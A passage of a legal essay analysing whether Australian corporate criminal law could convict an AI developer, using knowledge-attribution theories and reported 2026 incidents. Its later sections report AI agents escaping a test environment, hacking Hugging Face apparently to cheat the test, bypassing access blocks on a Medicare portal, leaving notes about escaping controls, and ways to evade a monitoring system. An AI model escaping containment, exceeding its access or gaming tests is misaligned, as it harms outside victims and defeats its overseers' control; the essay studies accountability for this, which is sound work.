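Diamantis has continued to look for a satisfactory rule. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis 2023) sets out criteria for models that hold one party responsible for an algorithm's harm, including good outcomes and a realistic prospect of adoption, and finds that most available models fail them. His CV lists a 2025 article called *Reasonable AI: A Negligence Standard* (Diamantis 2026). Negligence avoids the need to find a state of mind, but it would not be enough for insider trading or any other offence that requires knowledge.

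### Measuring what a company could find out

A company can't sensibly be said to know everything on its servers. Otto can find an address in his notebook in seconds, but a bank may hold millions of emails that nobody has read since they arrived. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a formula for deciding which facts count. It measures how quickly and reliably the company can establish a fact, and gives each available method of doing so a score:

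score = 1 / (1 + *T*/*R*) × (1 − *e*)

*T* is the time the method is expected to take, *R* is a reference time chosen to suit the context, and *e* is the overall probability of error, including the risks of missing the right document, misstating its contents and making a mistake when checking the answer. The company's score for a fact is the score of its highest-scoring method. If this reaches a chosen threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact.

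Perrier tested the formula on two imaginary companies with the same 62 documents. One used a slow keyword search, and the other used an AI system that searched by meaning and then checked the answer. The threshold was 0.7. For one question, both methods found the answer without error, the keyword search in 5.90 seconds and the AI system in 2.06. A reference time of ten seconds gives Perrier's scores:

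- keyword search: 1 / (1 + 0.590) × 1 = 0.63
- AI system: 1 / (1 + 0.206) × 1 = 0.83

Of the two companies, therefore, only the one with the AI system knows the fact. The system must be accurate as well as fast, because its score would also fall below 0.7 if more than about 15% of its checks were wrong. Some of the documents used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. On two of the four questions, the keyword search missed documents it needed and scored zero.

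The example also shows a flaw in Perrier's test for actual knowledge, which requires the company to have run the search and its score to reach the threshold. The company with the keyword search ran it and got the right answer, but does not count as knowing the answer because the search took nearly six seconds. With a reference time of one minute, its score would be 0.91 and it would count as knowing. A court would need a good reason for its choice of reference time and for its choice of threshold, which Perrier leaves to later research.

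The approach is more useful when a company could have found something out but didn't. If the company ought to have known, lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which would not satisfy the Australian Code, where knowledge means awareness, but could help to prove negligence. A company is more at fault if it deliberately avoids the truth. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transactions that suggest sanctions evasion. A simple query would find them in seconds, but a senior manager tells staff not to run any new checks until the next scheduled audit. The firm has no excuse for not running such a quick query, but the manager's instruction is much better evidence of fault than any score.

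### Intention in the design of a system

Bant's theory of systems intentionality, which grew out of the Australian culture provisions, relies on evidence about how a company has arranged its work. Its central idea is that a system is a way of achieving some purpose, so a company shows what it intends by the systems it adopts and keeps. A court can examine a system's design, its default settings and the checks the company left out, without first finding a guilty employee.

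Suppose, for example, that a financial company's software deducts a monthly advice fee from each customer's account, starting by default when the customer joins and continuing until someone stops it. The software does not check whether the customer has received any advice, and nobody audits the fees. Thousands of customers pay for years without receiving advice. The programmers assumed that the advisers were doing their job, and the advisers assumed that somebody else was monitoring the fees.

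On Bant's theory, the software was working as the company had set it up, even if the company calls this an administrative error. By default, the fee did not depend on the service, and the lack of any audit allowed this to continue. A court could therefore infer that the company intended to charge customers whether or not they received advice.

That looks more like recklessness than knowledge that particular customers had received none, so a prosecutor might still have trouble proving an offence that requires knowledge.

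Under Bant's theory, a company can still make a genuine mistake. Suppose a faulty update charges every customer twice in one month. The second charge is contrary to the system's design, and a company with proper checks would soon find the error and refund the money. If the company discovers the error and lets the charges continue, it can no longer plausibly call them a mistake. A court might also be suspicious if the company's errors nearly always made it money.

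There is a risk of treating carelessness as intention, which is also the main problem with route (d) of section 12.3. A careless company and a greedy one might both fail to audit their fees. One missing audit should not be enough to prove intention, but years of complaints that led to no change would be much stronger evidence.

Bant and Diamantis could reach different results in the trading example. If the institution gave the algorithm access to the advisers' files, set it to maximise profit and never checked how it chose its trades, either approach could find the institution at fault. But suppose the institution had blocked access to the files and tested the algorithm carefully, and the algorithm still obtained the information in a way nobody could reasonably have expected. The trades would look just as suspicious, so Diamantis's comparison with human traders would still suggest knowledge.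 Bant's theory would treat the trading as a mistake, provided that the institution stopped it when it found out. That seems the fairer result, because the institution had done what it could to prevent the offence.

Bant's theory also fits section 12.3 fairly easily, since an automated procedure is plausibly a "course of conduct" or "practice" within the definition of culture. But the theory deals only with fault, so the prosecutor would still need to prove a human act under section 12.2 and, on the Attorney-General's Department's reading, a guilty human too.

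## Whether an AI developer could be convicted for a failed safety culture

Section 12.3 does not create an offence. A prosecutor must charge the company under another provision of federal law and connect its culture to breaches of that provision. An AI developer therefore could not be convicted under section 12.3 merely for rushing its tests and overruling its safety staff.

AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have started breaking into other organisations' computers. The Code's computer offences are therefore the obvious ones to consider.

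### A test that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on its agents with some of their safeguards reduced. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes how the agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

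Suppose the victim had been a company in Sydney, and the agents had copied private data from its computers and altered some files.

This is plausible, because an OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website on 18 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got past repeated access blocks on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the prime minister said there was no evidence of access to personal information. OpenAI later apologised (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

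The hypothetical Sydney case would be easier to prosecute than the Medicare one, because a developer running a hacking test has more reason to expect a break-in than a developer whose agent is looking up drug spending.

### Who caused the access

The *Criminal Code Act 1995* has four offences that might apply:

| Section | What the defendant must cause | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
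| 478.1 | Unauthorised access to, or modification of, data behind an access control system | Intends the access or modification and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 477.2 | Unauthorised modification of data | Knows it is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it will impair data or access to data | 10 years |
| 477.3 | Unauthorised impairment of electronic communication | Knows it is unauthorised | 10 years |
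| 477.1 | Any unauthorised access, modification or impairment of these kinds | Knows it is unauthorised and intends to use it to commit or assist a serious offence | The same as for the serious offence |

A court can't imprison a company, so it would impose a fine instead.

Section 12.2 attributes the acts of an "employee, agent or officer" to the company, but "agent" there has its older legal meaning of a person with authority to act for someone else. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the prosecutor would have to rely on the acts of the employees who set up and launched the test.

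Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it", and the access can be an indirect effect of running a computer. Employees who launched hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards, in an environment the agents could get out of, probably contributed substantially to the access. The defence might reply that the agents chose the target. Courts sometimes treat another person's free choice as breaking the chain of causation, but an AI agent isn't a person, and these agents were doing roughly what they had been told to do in the test, though on the wrong company's computers.

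Australian jurisdiction probably covers the launch even though it took place in California. The Code gives these offences "category A" jurisdiction, which extends to overseas conduct that has a result in Australia, such as access to a computer in Sydney.

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, argues that no existing offence squarely fits the Hugging Face break-in, because an AI cannot commit a crime and existing doctrines require a guilty human. His argument is mainly about American and English law. In Australia, the staff's own conduct seems to satisfy the physical element, and the serious difficulty is proving fault.

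### Who knew about it

All four offences require knowledge that the access or modification was unauthorised. An engineer who believed the test environment was sealed lacked that knowledge. An engineer who realised it might leak was at most reckless, unless an escape was so likely that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

An offence under section 477.2 may be easier to prove. The section doesn't expressly require the defendant to intend the modification, so recklessness about that result is arguably enough under the Code's default rule. The prosecutor could then argue that the staff took an unjustifiable risk that the agents would alter outside data, and knew that any alteration would be unauthorised. The defence would answer that nobody can know a modification is unauthorised without knowing that there is one. A court might also doubt the prosecutor's reading because it would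 make the ten-year offence easier to prove than the two-year offence.

The Attorney-General's Department reads section 12.3 as requiring at least one employee to be guilty before the company can be guilty. Suppose an engineer saw in the logs that agents had entered an outside company's computers, then restarted the same test without closing the gap that allowed it. The engineer might well have known that the agents would do it again. If colleagues routinely did the same as the engineer and reasonably expected managers to accept it, the section's corporate culture provisions could make the company guilty too. No public information about the Hugging Face break-in establishes that an employee did this.

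Colvin's reading doesn't require a guilty engineer, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer's culture tolerated unauthorised access in particular. A practice of treating every escape as useful data, and never stopping the test or telling the victim, might be enough, but understaffed monitoring probably wouldn't be. The department also interprets "permitted" as giving someone permission to commit the offence, so failing to prevent it isn't enough.

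Route (d) looks the most promising for a prosecutor. A developer that never required its staff to keep agents out of other people's computers has arguably failed to maintain a culture of compliance with the hacking laws. On Clough and Mulhern's view, a court would then have to attribute knowledge to the company. But that would treat something very close to negligence as knowledge, and a judge would probably try hard to avoid doing so.

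If Parliament adopted Diamantis's approach, a conviction would be much easier. The developer built the agents, could shut them down and wanted the results of the test, so the agents' acts would probably count as its own under the control and benefit tests. A court would then ask what it would infer if employees had behaved the same way. If 700 employees broke into another company's computers, nobody would doubt that they knew they had no permission. The agents' written records might support that inference. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve records, including notes its agent had left for itself about escaping its controls.

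Slabe objects that a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove, and that Diamantis's rule takes no account of the company's precautions. The first objection has little force when hundreds of agents took part. The second is serious, as the example of the careful trading institution showed. Diamantis suggests adding a test of corporate ethos, which would help a careful developer, but the prosecutor would again have to prove culture.

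Under Bant's model of systems intentionality, a closed test environment suggests that the developer meant to keep the agents inside, so a first escape looks like a mistake. Repeated escapes would look much less like a mistake if the developer changed nothing in response, but the court would still need to know how often they happened. Eighty escapes in a hundred tests would suggest that the developer knew an agent would escape in the next test. If there were eighty in a million, another escape would be likely at some point, but it would be a stretch to say the developer knew it would happen in the particular test before the court.

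### What could prove the culture

The figure of eighty comes from an allegation in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Even if they are true, losing control of an agent inside a test environment isn't unauthorised access to someone else's computer, so a prosecutor would need to know how many of the incidents involved outsiders.

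If nobody read the warnings, they are evidence of poor systems. But if a manager read them and told staff to carry on, they are evidence of tolerance, which is much closer to what route (c) requires.

The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reports another possible warning. Investigators found that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weeks and compromised two user accounts. This would be strong evidence if OpenAI's staff had noticed the activity at the time, but the report came out in September.

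The Medicare access in June also came before the July attack, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it discovered the access only in mid-August, while reviewing past activity because of Hugging Face. If so, the access couldn't have been a warning in July. It does suggest weak monitoring, as nobody at the company noticed for about two months.

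There is also independent evidence of weak monitoring. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July. When the evaluators began their work, OpenAI was not monitoring runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The evaluators had deep access to the system, so their findings deserve more weight than an allegation in a lawsuit. The findings are evidence that OpenAI failed to monitor its agents properly, but a company can fail in that way without approving of hacking.

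The evidence from staff is more personal and harder to assess. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) says that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's opinion of the culture would not help a prosecutor much, but his evidence would be more useful if he could describe particular decisions, such as a manager refusing to delay a release.

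OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the Associated Press reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". There has been no finding on which account is correct. If the researchers are right, their colleagues may have learned to keep quiet, and Comino would treat that sort of practical lesson about rewards and punishments as evidence of culture.

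OpenAI can point to its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of its standards. One reported problem was that the model had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. This is relevant to a hacking charge because it suggests OpenAI was prepared to give up a release over the kind of behaviour that leads to unauthorised access. It also weakens any general claim that OpenAI always puts releasing models ahead of safety.

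But a charge over the break-in would concern OpenAI's culture in July. The company shelved the model in September, after the scandal, and dismissed the researchers in October. A jury could infer something about the culture in July from either decision, but emails and test records from the weeks before the attack would be far better evidence.

### Negligence and failure to prevent

Most of this evidence fits negligence better than knowledge, and section 12.4 lets a court judge the company's conduct as a whole. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* says the company must meet the standard of a reasonable corporate actor, even if its staff have limited abilities. Poor supervision counts as evidence of negligence, and so would an escape route that one team knew about and another didn't.

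The standard is still demanding, because a lack of due diligence alone is not enough. OpenAI might point out that other developers made similar mistakes. Slabe notes that Anthropic checked its own tests after the Hugging Face break-in and found three intrusions it had missed. They came from environments it had failed to seal because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure. This shows the error was common, but a jury could decide the whole industry had been careless.

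None of that helps in the Sydney case, because none of the four computer offences can be committed by negligence. Parliament would have to create a new offence, such as negligently allowing an AI system to gain unauthorised access to a computer. Slabe cites as a precedent the workplace manslaughter offences, whose introduction he led while working in Australian government. They apply when negligence causes a death at work, and employers can be fined tens of millions of dollars.

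A failure-to-prevent offence would go further by moving the burden of proof. Under an offence added to the Code in 2024, a company is guilty if an associate, such as an employee or contractor, bribes a foreign official for the company's gain. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the company was at fault, but the company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery.

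Parliament couldn't extend this offence to AI agents just by adding hacking to it, because the offence depends on an associate committing a crime. Slabe's proposal avoids this problem by basing the offence on harm. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, so a test would count. The company would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

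This seems the best fit for the Sydney case, since the trial would be about the safeguards and nobody would have to guess what the company knew. But if agents look at non-sensitive files and do little damage, as they seem to have done on the Medicare portal, a high threshold would excuse the developer no matter how reckless its testing was. Shifting the burden also means that a careful company with poor records could be convicted, although Slabe answers that the company holds the evidence.

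Civil claims are easier to bring than criminal charges. California has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) describes a claim that the attack was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim resembles negligence and doesn't require proof of a guilty mind.

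The state can also sue even if the victim doesn't, which matters because Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on repairs instead of suing. Slabe thinks damages are not enough, because they move money between two parties without condemning what happened. He is right that a conviction carries a stigma, but a large civil judgment may deter a developer just as well if it is mainly worried about its finances.

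### The case for prosecuting, and the risk to safety records

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Baker (2026) argues for using existing criminal law against AI companies and the people who run them, including Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He says that developers know their products are dangerous, so testing them without proper safeguards is like driving drunk. One of his examples is an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes.

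Baker's analogy to drunk driving is good, but it undermines his claim that existing laws are enough. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, because legislatures made it one and set a blood alcohol limit. The Code's computer offences include no equivalent for testing an AI agent without proper safeguards. Baker's argument therefore supports creating such an offence, and someone would have to define the safeguards.

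Interviewed in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* (Marcus, 2026), the American law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that prosecutors should investigate before anyone decides whether the law applies. She says the many experts who doubt that OpenAI is criminally liable are assuming that no internal document shows responsibility. Whistleblowers have already made allegations that could bear on the company's state of mind, and a subpoena would show who knew what and when. Such evidence matters just as much under section 12.3, where the outcome depends on what managers knew of earlier escapes and how they responded.

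Officials have opened some inquiries, though most are not criminal. The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and Altman, but it concerns ChatGPT rather than the break-ins. Alabama's investigation concerns Hugging Face, but it is about consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

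TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the Australian government would investigate whether the Medicare hack broke the law. In an earlier, separate matter, Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk?* reports that the Australian chapter of the campaign group PauseAI said it had referred OpenAI to federal police in 2025 over a newly released agent. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of criminal charges against a developer over an agent's break-in.

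Prosecutions based on culture could also make developers less safe. The best evidence against a company would be its own incident logs, test reports and staff warnings. A developer that recorded 80 losses of control could be easier to prosecute than one that had just as many but kept no records, because the second could claim it didn't know about them. Company lawyers might therefore tell staff to raise safety concerns by telephone rather than in writing, or to run fewer tests.

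Negligence and failure-to-prevent offences reduce this risk, because a company without records would struggle to show that it had supervised its agents properly. Under section 12.3, the effect of missing logs depends on the charge. They might help to prove that a company failed to require compliance, but they would make it harder to prove that anyone knew about the access. Parliament could require developers to record and report serious incidents, and penalise those that did not. It could also limit the use of those reports as evidence against a company that reported promptly and fixed the problem.
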